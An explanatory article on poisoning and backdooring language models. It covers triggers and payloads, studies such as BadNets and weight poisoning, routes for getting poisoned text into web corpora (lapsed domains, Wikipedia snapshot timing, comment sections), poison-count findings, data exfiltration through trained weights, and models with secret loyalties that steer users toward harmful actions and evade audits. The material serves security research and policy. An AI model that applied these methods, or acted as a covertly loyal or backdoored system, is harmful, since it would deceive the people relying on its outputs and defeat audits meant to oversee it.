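# Data poisoning, backdoors and watermarks in large language models: how a tampered model shapes decisions without stealing data

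## How a language model is built and where it can be tampered with

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts the next word well across a vast collection of writing. They then train it further to answer questions, write code or operate other software. Data poisoning means placing material in the training data to change what the model learns. One possible result is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. Researchers first built backdoors into programs that label images, and turned to language models as those came into wide use. The harm comes from what people and other software do with the model's answers, so the attacker doesn't need to take anything from the victim.

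### What the model computes

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Given "The capital of France is", a good model might put 95 per cent on "Paris" and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. The program picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a full answer comes out one token at a time. In symbols, the model computes

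p(next token | text so far; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, the numbers that determine the output. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, write the whole system more compactly, as a function from text to text with θ as its parameters.

Each weight is the strength of one connection between simple processing units, called neurons, which are arranged in layers. During training, software gives the model a passage, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Training produces the resulting patterns, and nobody writes them by hand, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. An auditor can search a conventional program's source code for the line that causes a fault, but a language model stores grammar, geography and any planted behaviour together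 in the same unlabelled numbers.

### From web text to a released model

Developers and data workers first gather text from across the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful material. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. No team can read that much, so developers rely on automatic filters, and anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting a few lines into the training data. Companies that sell or publish ready-made datasets can insert text more directly.

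Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, comes next. The model learns to predict the collected text, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Outsiders cannot normally reach the weights at this point, but employees and whoever runs the hardware can. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, stresses that insiders already have valid credentials and know the systems. It cites press accounts of an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code.

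A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers improve it through post-training. They train the model on example answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's check. The datasets are small and carefully made, often with material from many human contributors. Each contributor supplies a far larger share of this data than a web author does of the pretraining text.

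At release, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access. Customers can then change the weights only if the developer also offers fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller dataset. The developer can instead publish the weights. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, alter it and upload it again under the same name or a similar one, and the original developer cannot recall the copies. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most organisations start with somebody else's model and inherit whatever it contains. They may also buy a version that a third party has fine-tuned. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in speech models, lists a compromised model provider, a malicious insider and a poisoned later training stage among the realistic points of access. Updates after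 release usually involve more fine-tuning, which creates further opportunities for tampering.

Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that there had been no sightings of hidden triggers outside the laboratory, and that most public cases were academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts. This offers some reassurance, but only a limited amount, because victims of a well-made backdoor would see no sign of it.

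### Poisoning, backdoors and the condition that defines them

NIST calls an attack data poisoning when the attacker controls part of the training data, and model poisoning when the attacker controls the model's weights. Neither term is a synonym for "backdoor". A clumsy poisoner may only make the model worse, and an attacker who controls the weights can install a backdoor without writing any training documents.

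A backdoor, which some writers call a "trojan", has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that activates the hidden behaviour, such as a string of characters, a date or a topic. The payload is what the model does once the trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. The poison rate is the share of the data that is poisoned. It can mislead if read alone, because 100 poisoned documents take the attacker the same work whether they make up 0.01 per cent of a million documents or 0.00001 per cent of a billion.

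Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set out a formal condition with two parts, and later definitions keep its shape. Adapted to language models, it runs as follows. Let θ be the weights of an honestly trained model and θ′ the altered weights. Let P(x) equal 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The altered model has a backdoor when:

1. for every x with P(x) = 0, the model with weights θ′ gives the same output as the model with weights θ, or nearly so;
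2. for every x with P(x) = 1, the model with weights θ′ gives the payload, where the model with weights θ would have given something else.

In practice the attacker doesn't have to meet part 1 in full, because the buyer has no honest copy to compare against. In the setting that Gu and colleagues describe, the buyer tests the model on a private set of questions and accepts it if its accuracy clears a threshold. The altered model can therefore differ from the honest one in many small ways, as long as it scores well. Since the test questions don't contain the trigger, a good score doesn't show whether the model meets part 2.

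Gaperon, a family of English and French models studied in *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), contains a harmless example of a trigger and its payload. Its developers deliberately trained the models to switch languages. When a certain three-word phrase in mock Latin (the trigger) follows an English prompt, the model continues in French (the payload). A second phrase produces German. Given the prompt "The recipe calls for two eggs and" without a trigger, the model gives nearly all the probability for the next token to English words and continues with something like "a cup of flour". With the first phrase appended, the probability moves to French words.

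To measure the backdoor, a tester could run 200 English prompts with the phrase and use language-identification software to count the replies in French. If there were 198, the attack success rate would be 99 per cent, the highest figure Antoun and colleagues give for Gaperon. The tester would then run the same prompts without the phrase and look for any change from normal English. Someone who did not know the phrase would have a much harder time, because even a three-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens leaves a thousand trillion combinations to try.

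Real models follow the trigger condition P(x) only approximately. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. The chance of discovering a backdoor by accident is therefore somewhat higher than calculated. Planting a backdoor can also fail. Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, another model family, whose pretraining text included 50 conversations, repeated twice, that paired a trigger with German replies. In early tests, the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger, and the researchers suspect that there were too few examples.

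### From image classifiers to language models

*BadNets* usually gets the credit for the idea of a backdoor in a neural network, although Krčo and colleagues point to an earlier example, a hidden trojan by Geigel in 2013. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on a network that reads handwritten digits. They added images with a bright pixel in one corner and a false label to the training set. Across 90 variants of the attack, the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 99.91 per cent of marked images.

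In their next test, on road signs, a mark about the size of a Post-it note caused the network to classify more than 90 per cent of stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the mark was a yellow square, average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0 to 89.3 per cent. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

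Their last experiment is the most relevant to language models because it tested whether a backdoor survives retraining. They took a tampered network for US signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9 per cent on clean Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent on marked ones. When they strengthened the backdoor by amplifying the neurons that respond to the mark by a factor of 20, accuracy on marked signs fell to 45.1 per cent. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3 per cent, which made the backdoor easier to notice.

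Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied the same problem for text in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. They tampered with BERT, an early pretrained language model, and then fine-tuned it on clean data, as a victim would, to classify film reviews, toxic posts and spam. The attacker does not control the final weights, so they must choose initial weights whose backdoor will survive the victim's fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues did this by penalising changes that the victim's training would tend to reverse. They also used rare letter strings as triggers because ordinary fine-tuning data would seldom contain them.

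On film reviews, the trigger made the model classify every negative review as positive. An untampered model made that mistake on 4.2 per cent of the same reviews. Accuracy on clean reviews was 92.3 per cent, against 92.9 per cent for the untampered model. On spam, the attack's success rate was just under 60 per cent when it left normal filtering intact. A higher learning rate and smaller batches in the victim's own training cut the success rate on film reviews to 63.1 per cent. In a further test, the triggers were the names of five technology companies, and the model classified any negative sentence with one of the names inserted as positive. The researchers imagined an attacker offering the weights as a mirror of a standard release, or as a version specialised for some field.

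Tampering can only make a classifier output wrong labels, but it can change the behavior of a model that writes text in many more ways. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists recent attacks, including ones that make models give slanted opinions, write exploitable code or comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

### Other things that can be planted

Unlike a backdoor, implanted false information does not need a trigger. Suppose someone alters a model so that it dates the opening of the Golden Gate Bridge to 1931 instead of 1937. Everyone who asks gets the wrong year, so the model does not meet part 1 of the backdoor condition for that question. The change stays hidden because few testers will happen to ask about such a narrow subject.

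A watermark is a signal someone adds to recognise a model or its output later. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choices that the holder of a key can detect. A model watermark is a hidden response trained into the weights so that the owner can prove where a copy came from. It can meet both parts of the backdoor condition, and then only its purpose distinguishes it from an attack.

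Unlike all of these, prompt injection relies on instructions that the attacker places in material the model reads at the time of use, such as a web page. It exploits the fact, emphasised by NIST, that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. It leaves the weights unchanged and lasts only as long as the hostile text remains in the input, whereas a change planted in the model is present in every copy.

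Models also produce false statements without any tampering, but these ordinary errors are not part of an attacker's plan. The distinction is not always clear, however. Reese and colleagues found that models learn faulty shortcuts from clean data, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, which an attacker may be able to exploit much like a planted trigger.

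## Why corrupting a model differs from stealing data

Information security has three goals. Confidentiality means that people see only the information they have a right to see. Integrity means that nobody alters information or systems without authority. Availability means that people can use a system when they need it. Copying a company's customer records breaches confidentiality, whereas planting a backdoor breaches integrity and may do so without exposing any of the company's secrets.

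Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), apply the security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability to AI. Confidentiality covers a model's weights, its training data, and what users type in and get back. Integrity also covers the weights and training data, along with the computers that train and run the model. They argue that companies protect availability without much prompting because an outage immediately costs them money. RAND, a US research organisation, has published a detailed study on protecting the confidentiality of weights from thieves, but they say there is nothing comparable for integrity.

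The same file can need little protection against disclosure but strong protection against modification. FIPS 199, the NIST standard for rating federal information systems, rates the possible harm from unauthorised disclosure and unauthorised modification separately, each as limited, serious, or severe to catastrophic. Disclosure of an open-weight model hardly matters, since anyone can download it. But if an agency uses that model to decide who gets a licence, unauthorised modification could cause serious harm or worse.

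| Attack | Goal breached |
|---|---|
| Copying weights or training data | Confidentiality |
| Questioning a model until it repeats its training data | Confidentiality |
| Planting a backdoor or a false fact | Integrity |
| Replacing the weights with a tampered version | Integrity |
| Prompt injection | Integrity, and also confidentiality if the model then reveals secrets |
| Flooding a model with requests | Availability |
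| Poisoning that makes a model worse at everything | Availability or integrity, depending on the author |

Sources disagree on whether poisoning that ruins a model's general performance is an attack on availability or integrity. NIST classes it as an attack on availability, at least for models that classify and predict. So does *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learning components, because a model can be too inaccurate to use. Banerjee and Aarne class it as an attack on integrity, because someone has altered the model without authority. *SoK*, a 2018 survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, had already noted that attacks on integrity and availability are close in aim and method. All of these sources would, however, class backdoors as attacks on integrity.

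### A bid-scoring model with no internet connection

Suppose a city procurement office uses a language model to score bids for road repairs. The model runs on the office's own server, which has no internet connection because the bids contain trade secrets. A contractor fine-tuned an open-weight model and planted a backdoor in it, and staff carried it in on a disk. When a bid contains a certain stock phrase about drainage, the model raises the score by about ten points out of 100. A paving firm colluding with the contractor includes the phrase, scores 86 instead of 76, and beats an honest rival that scored 81.

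The office's security measures are sensible and work as intended, but they don't stop this attack. Encryption prevents a thief who takes the disks from reading the bids, but the server has to decrypt each bid before the model can score it, and decrypting the model's weights leaves the backdoor intact. Access logs record who opened which file and when, so on the day of the fraud they show only an official's normal work. Software that monitors outgoing traffic finds nothing because the attack sends no data out. The model only displays a score on a screen, as the office expects.

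The attacker doesn't need a connection to the model either. NIST observes that, among published attacks on predictive models, only backdoors require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. A public tender gives the firm control over an input, because bidders submit text that the model reads. The firm learns whether the backdoor worked when the city announces the winner.

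A digital signature can show that the file on the server matches the file the contractor signed, so it would reveal whether someone swapped the weights in transit. It would not reveal this backdoor, which was already in the file when the contractor signed it. Banerjee makes the general point, in an essay that preceded the IAPS report, that even perfect protection of the weights against theft leaves open whether someone has altered them.

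### From the break-in to the clean-up

An attacker who tampers with a model puts material into the victim's system through a dataset, a fine-tuning job or a replacement file and, unlike a data thief, doesn't need to get any information out.

The timing also differs. A thief has the data as soon as it is copied, although misuse may follow for years. A backdoor does no damage until its trigger appears, and then the harm comes one decision at a time. If the paving firm never bids, the city loses nothing. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an invented scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons a popular coding model. The developer takes nine months to discover the tampering, and by then banks, defence contractors and government agencies have all installed flawed code.

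Thieves can leave evidence such as a login at an odd hour, a large transfer, or stolen files for sale. According to Banerjee and Aarne, poisoned training examples leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished model. Cruder tampering, such as setting many weights to zero or adding random noise to them, is easier to detect because the developer can compare the model with saved snapshots. Banerjee adds that developers in a hurry may never make the comparison. The procurement office couldn't make it, because it has one copy of the model and no snapshots. The clearest evidence would be the poisoned examples, which the contractor has.

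Victims of theft may not notice for a long time either, since copying leaves the original in place. But stolen data often surfaces somewhere, while a wrong score looks like any other score. Judging bids is partly a matter of opinion, so there is no answer key to show that the score should have been 76. Banerjee compares such tampering to Stuxnet, software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges while reporting normal readings to their operators.

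The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an exercise in which auditors searched a model for a secret aim that researchers had deliberately given it. Auditors who could examine both the weights and the training data found the aim, while a team that could only question the model did not. The procurement office has the weights but not the data, so its chances are somewhere in between, and it would first have to suspect tampering.

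Recovering from data theft is painful, but the steps are familiar. The victim closes the security hole, changes passwords and keys, and warns the people affected. The stolen data can't be made secret again, but the system works as well as it did before. After tampering, closing the hole leaves the altered model running. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists the disruption of replacing and reverifying models among the consequences. Restoring a backup won't help the procurement office, because its model had the backdoor from the first day.

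The office would then need to rescore every tender since the model arrived, using a model it trusts, and decide what to do about roads that the wrong firm has half built. If investigators found the drainage phrase, they could start with the bids that contain it or something close to it. Without the phrase, they would have to treat every award as suspect. In the IAPS scenario, which is an extreme case, companies and governments end up rewriting years of software because they can't tell sound code from poisoned code. Banerjee himself has doubts about the scenario, because a backdoor that activated on all American code would quite plausibly show up in testing before release.

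### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or slower, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. If a sabotaged model scored road bids more or less at random, officials would soon complain. A subverted model can score nearly every bid accurately while unfairly favoring one firm.

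Developers constantly measure performance, so sabotage is relatively easy to notice. But Banerjee says that an attack could harm real work without lowering benchmark scores, and that developers can't tell from a drop in scores alone what caused it. States have tried to sabotage other technologies. In Operation Merlin, for example, the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. Banerjee and Aarne think similar attacks on AI are unlikely for now but plausible once AI becomes central to weapons.

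They rank three kinds of subversion. Systematic ideological bias, such as sympathy with the Chinese Communist Party, worries them least. It could do a lot of harm if a whole government relied on the model, but it appears across many answers, so evaluators can find it by asking political questions repeatedly. Removing it is harder, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A basic backdoor worries them more because it can stay dormant during tests. They consider a sophisticated secret loyalty the worst in the long term. A model with such a loyalty uses its own judgement to work for the attacker in many different situations, without a trigger.

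In the procurement office, a biased model might mark up all domestic firms. A model with a basic backdoor would respond to the drainage phrase. A secretly loyal model might also draft tender rules that suit the paving firm and play down complaints about its work, though nobody had specified either action in advance. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker could use the same method to create a backdoor or a secret loyalty, and that the difference is mainly in the model's capabilities. They judged that current models could not yet scheme on someone's behalf, but expected that to change soon.

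Banerjee's concern about secret loyalties rests on the assumptions that training can reliably instil a particular disposition and that its presence is hard to prove afterwards. He finds both plausible but is fairly uncertain. He is also unsure how much to worry about basic backdoors, because a common trigger will probably come up in testing and a rare one affects only the few texts that contain it. This trade-off doesn't affect the paving firm, which writes its own bid and can put the phrase wherever it likes.

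Later work complicates the top of the ranking. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The models pushed users towards extreme, harmful actions in favour of one politician, but only under narrow conditions, and otherwise behaved as ordinary assistants. As the title indicates, the loyalty could escape audits that relied on questioning the model from outside.

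A loyalty that activates only in a narrow range of situations is partly a backdoor. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore describes models with secret loyalties on two scales, one for how wide a range of situations triggers the behaviour and one for how freely the model then chooses what to do. Lamerton and Roger's models are near the narrow end of the first scale. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, mentions a leading model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A planted loyalty might produce this sort of behaviour, but the case doesn't establish that anyone planted one on purpose.

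Banerjee and Aarne doubt that ordinary criminals would tamper with models, because ransomware and data theft pay better and take less skill. They consider a trader who biases a financial model to profit from its bad advice, but they see too many obstacles, including uncertainty about how much the model affects actual trades. The road contract has fewer of these problems, since the city uses the score directly to award the contract and pays the winner. The firm's main difficulty is getting a tampered model into that particular office.

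### Malware in a model file

A model file can also carry ordinary malware, which is a separate problem. Microsoft explains in an article about its scanner for backdoored models that a language model consists of weights and the code that runs them. An attacker can hide malicious code in the file or its metadata that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. Like any other malware, it can then run commands, let the attacker back in or copy data out. Malware scanners are the first line of defence.

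A backdoor learned during training contains no malicious code for those scanners to find. It is part of the weights and acts only through the model's output, so the contractor's disk would correctly pass a malware scan. A file format that can hold only numbers would block hidden code but leave the backdoor intact.

### Where theft and tampering overlap

RAND puts altering, replacing and stealing a model in one category. That makes some sense for security staff, because a stolen password or a disloyal employee can lead to any of the three. Attackers can also use tampering and theft together.

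*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) shows how tampering with a model can be used to steal data. A company trains a model on its own private data, on a sealed platform, but uses training code from an outside supplier. The supplier never sees the data and can't communicate with the platform. The code makes the model memorise its training data while it learns its normal task. One method writes the data into the last binary digits of the weights, where changes barely affect the model's answers. A million weights with 16 spare digits each would hold two megabytes. Once the company publishes the model, the supplier can read the data back out. In one experiment, a text classifier with training data encoded in its weights leaked 70 per cent of a 10,000-document collection, with no loss of accuracy.

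Song and colleagues also found a way to extract training data without seeing the weights. The code adds made-up examples to the training set, with labels that encode the private data one bit at a time. The attacker later submits the same inputs to the trained model and recovers the data from its answers. The researchers accurately reconstructed 17 complete training images this way from a model that classified faces by gender. The attack fails if the attacker never gets access to the trained model. If the procurement office used such code to train a model on old bids, the bids would be safe as long as the model stayed on the office's server, but they would go with the model if the office shared it with another city.

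In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) achieved something similar with language models by tampering with the model that the victim later fine-tunes. Before releasing the model, the provider trains it to recite questions from its training data on command. After a company fine-tunes it on private questions and answers, the model can recite those questions too. Several common fine-tuning programs make this easier because, by default, they train the model to predict the users' questions as well as the answers. The provider can then collect the private questions through the company's public service.

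In tests on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, the researchers recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 private questions word for word, and up to 94.9 per cent when they knew the opening words. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 71.3 on a general-knowledge test with or without the backdoor. Further fine-tuning did not solve the problem. Adding mathematical privacy protection to the training helped only if the company accepted a substantially worse model.

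These attacks breach integrity first and then confidentiality. The same is true when a model that operates other software has a payload that sends files out. In that case, monitoring outgoing traffic may catch it.

Theft can also help an attacker manipulate a model's results. NIST notes that access to a model's weights can be crucial for stronger attacks, even if the attacker can't change them. Papernot and colleagues describe attackers who use stolen training data to build a substitute model and test inputs on it before trying the real one. A paving firm with a stolen copy of the scoring model could test a thousand drafts of its bid and submit the one with the highest score, corrupting the result without changing the office's model. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives the scores some protection, although less when the model is a lightly altered version of one that anybody can download.

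### What victims have to report

The duty to report a breach under European data protection law covers more than theft. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) call unauthorised or accidental alteration an "integrity breach". According to an EDPB summary (2025), an organisation that thinks a breach is likely to put people's rights at risk should notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

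The GDPR's duty to notify breaches covers only personal data, and the guidelines stress that many security incidents fall outside it. If a backdoor biases the office's choice between two paving companies' bids without exposing or changing anyone's personal data, that duty doesn't apply. It could apply if an intruder only read the CVs attached to one of the bids.

A model that scores job applicants, or bids from sole traders, is a harder case. A score attached to a named person is personal data, but it is debatable whether tampering with the model "alters" it. If an intruder swaps the weights on the office's server, a breach of security has made the stored scores wrong, which fits the definition fairly well. If a contractor delivers a model with a backdoor, nobody has broken in, and each score is wrong from the start, so no correct record has changed. On that reading there is nothing to notify,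 though the GDPR's general requirements of accuracy and fairness still apply. In either case, the 72-hour notification period begins only when the office becomes aware of the tampering, which a well-hidden backdoor may prevent indefinitely.

A serious enough failure could instead fall under other EU laws, including the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and the AI Act, whose reporting duties do not depend on personal data. The GDPR's rules may also loosen. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on simplifying them. That position would lengthen deadlines and revise which breaches organisations must notify, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), but no obligation had changed by early November. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported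 that negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position.

In the United States, state notification laws generally apply only when someone acquires or accesses personal information without authority, so a skewed score alone would not trigger them. Criminal law can cover the tampering itself. Banerjee and Aarne write that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies to insiders who tamper with a model when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested that law against an employee who had permission to work on the model they corrupted.

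## Poisoning the web text a model learns from

Because pretraining text comes mostly from the web, an outsider can try to plant a backdoor without breaking into the developer's systems, or even knowing who the developer will be. They post the poisoned text and wait for someone to collect it. For the backdoor to work, the text has to get through the developer's filters, and what the model learns from it has to last through post-training.

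### How an outsider's text reaches a training corpus

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an outsider could do it and what it would cost.

An attacker can poison a large collection of captioned images by buying lapsed domain names. For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, publishers distribute these collections as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images afresh. Whoever buys a lapsed domain on the list decides what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it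 took to compile. Researchers bought a few domains for each collection they studied, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The other method targets Wikipedia, so it is more relevant to language models. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia instead of the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot software reaches the page stays in that snapshot permanently. The software went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could usually predict when it would reach a page to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could alter the snapshot copies of 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles, leaving aside bans and limits on how fast an account can edit. The figure was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages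 they studied.

Both weaknesses have remedies. A publisher can add a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each image, so that download software can discard any file that has changed. Six of the datasets adopted this, but the check also discards harmless images, because websites change pictures for innocent reasons. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 collection, only 1.1 million matched their originals. Wikipedia could take its snapshots in random order, or hold them back for a day so that editors have time to undo malicious edits. The researchers searched two of the image collections for signs that anyone had used lapsed domains to poison them and found none.

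Neither remedy suits Common Crawl, the huge public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many corpora. It has no trusted original to compare a page with, and no editors to notice a bad change. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied one way in, the comment sections under articles and blog posts. To avoid harming real sites, they took archived pages, replaced the existing comments with their own text, and ran the result through the open-source filters behind Dolma 3, a large public training corpus. They multiplied three probabilities:

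P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So about 0.13 per cent of attempts would succeed, and an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. Their figure includes attempts on pages that have no comments at all, and an attacker who skipped those would need to try only about 6,300. Both figures are optimistic for the attacker because they assume that sites don't block bots and are based on one set of filters, while the big AI companies use their own.

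Developers filter their data, but the filters are poorly suited to catching planted comments. They score whole pages on language, layout and quality of writing, so a short comment hardly changes the score, and a false claim in decent English scores much like a true one. Most of the test pages failed the filters. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5 per cent of the time and pages with their natural comments 7.2 per cent, a difference that the researchers did not consider significant.

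Other routes fail, such as automated advertisements, whose text never reached the corpus because the crawler's text extractor reads a version of the page without it. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. Filtering therefore works much better against some payloads than others, and gibberish, the payload researchers have studied most, is among the easiest to remove.

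### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to describe an attacker's strength as a share of the training data. On that assumption, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

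The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using a fixed amount of computing well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times.

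Each poisoned document consisted of a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a gibberish payload of random tokens. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that gibberish is a practical payload because researchers can measure it in a raw pretrained model, whereas a payload such as insecure code shows up reliably only after further training.

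The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable. A perplexity of 100 means, loosely, that the average token had a probability of 1 per cent. Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and the attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. In the 250-document runs, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In Anthropic's charts of these runs, the increase ends at about 240 for the smallest model and reaches 400 to 500 for the two largest.

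The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the largest model's share of poison works out as follows:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard 12 billion training tokens, about 22 times their share for the larger model. The attack worked on both.

Souly and colleagues then tested a different payload, which switched a model's output from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and resumed training from a published snapshot taken halfway through its original training. They varied the poison rate between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the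 model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones required. They fitted a formula to the success rate, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

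success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The formula is a rough guide, since many others would fit the same runs. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the switch to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80 per cent, with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed in the smallest dataset from 20 to 90.

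The finding makes poisoning look easier, though perhaps less so than readers might infer from the headline number. Anthropic points out that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting text into the corpus. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

### Why the number might matter more than the share

A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in it corrects the association. Suppose that k poisoned documents follow the trigger with gibberish, and c clean documents contain the same string followed by normal text. A model that had simply learned the frequencies would, after the trigger, give gibberish a probability of about

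k / (k + c)

The size of the corpus doesn't appear in this expression. If c is zero, the result is 1 whether the model trains on 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. But if an attacker wanted a model to name Lyon as the capital of France, enlarging the corpus would add more sentences about Paris, c would grow, and 250 documents would make no difference.

Nobody has proved that this is why the count matters, and the explanation has gaps. It can't explain why 100 documents failed, since there was no contrary evidence in that case either. Training on text without the trigger can still wear a backdoor away, as it slowly did in the Pythia runs, because everything a model learns shares the same weights. Souly and colleagues also mention that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the larger volume of clean text they see.

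### Whether the effect outlasts post-training

The 72 models had only been pretrained, and the public rarely uses models at that stage. When Souly and colleagues gave the poisoned Pythia a simplified version of alignment training, it almost stopped switching to German. They state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

An earlier study had followed poisoned models through more stages of training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was poison, and then turned the models into chatbots using clean example answers and preference data. Three of the four payloads they tried had a measurable effect in the finished chatbot: producing gibberish, repeating the confidential instructions in the prompt, and a bias towards certain products or false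 facts. The bias needed no trigger.

The fourth payload, complying with harmful requests, did not survive. The trigger still often made those models produce incoherent text, but they did not give harmful answers more often than clean models did. The researchers suspect that their models, trained on about a twentieth of the usual data, weren't capable enough to learn the pattern.

The gibberish attack was the most durable. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the chatbots produced gibberish in up to 100 per cent of replies when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, they were indistinguishable from clean chatbots on the same measure. The attack persisted when Zhang and colleagues cut the rate to 0.001 per cent, or one million tokens.

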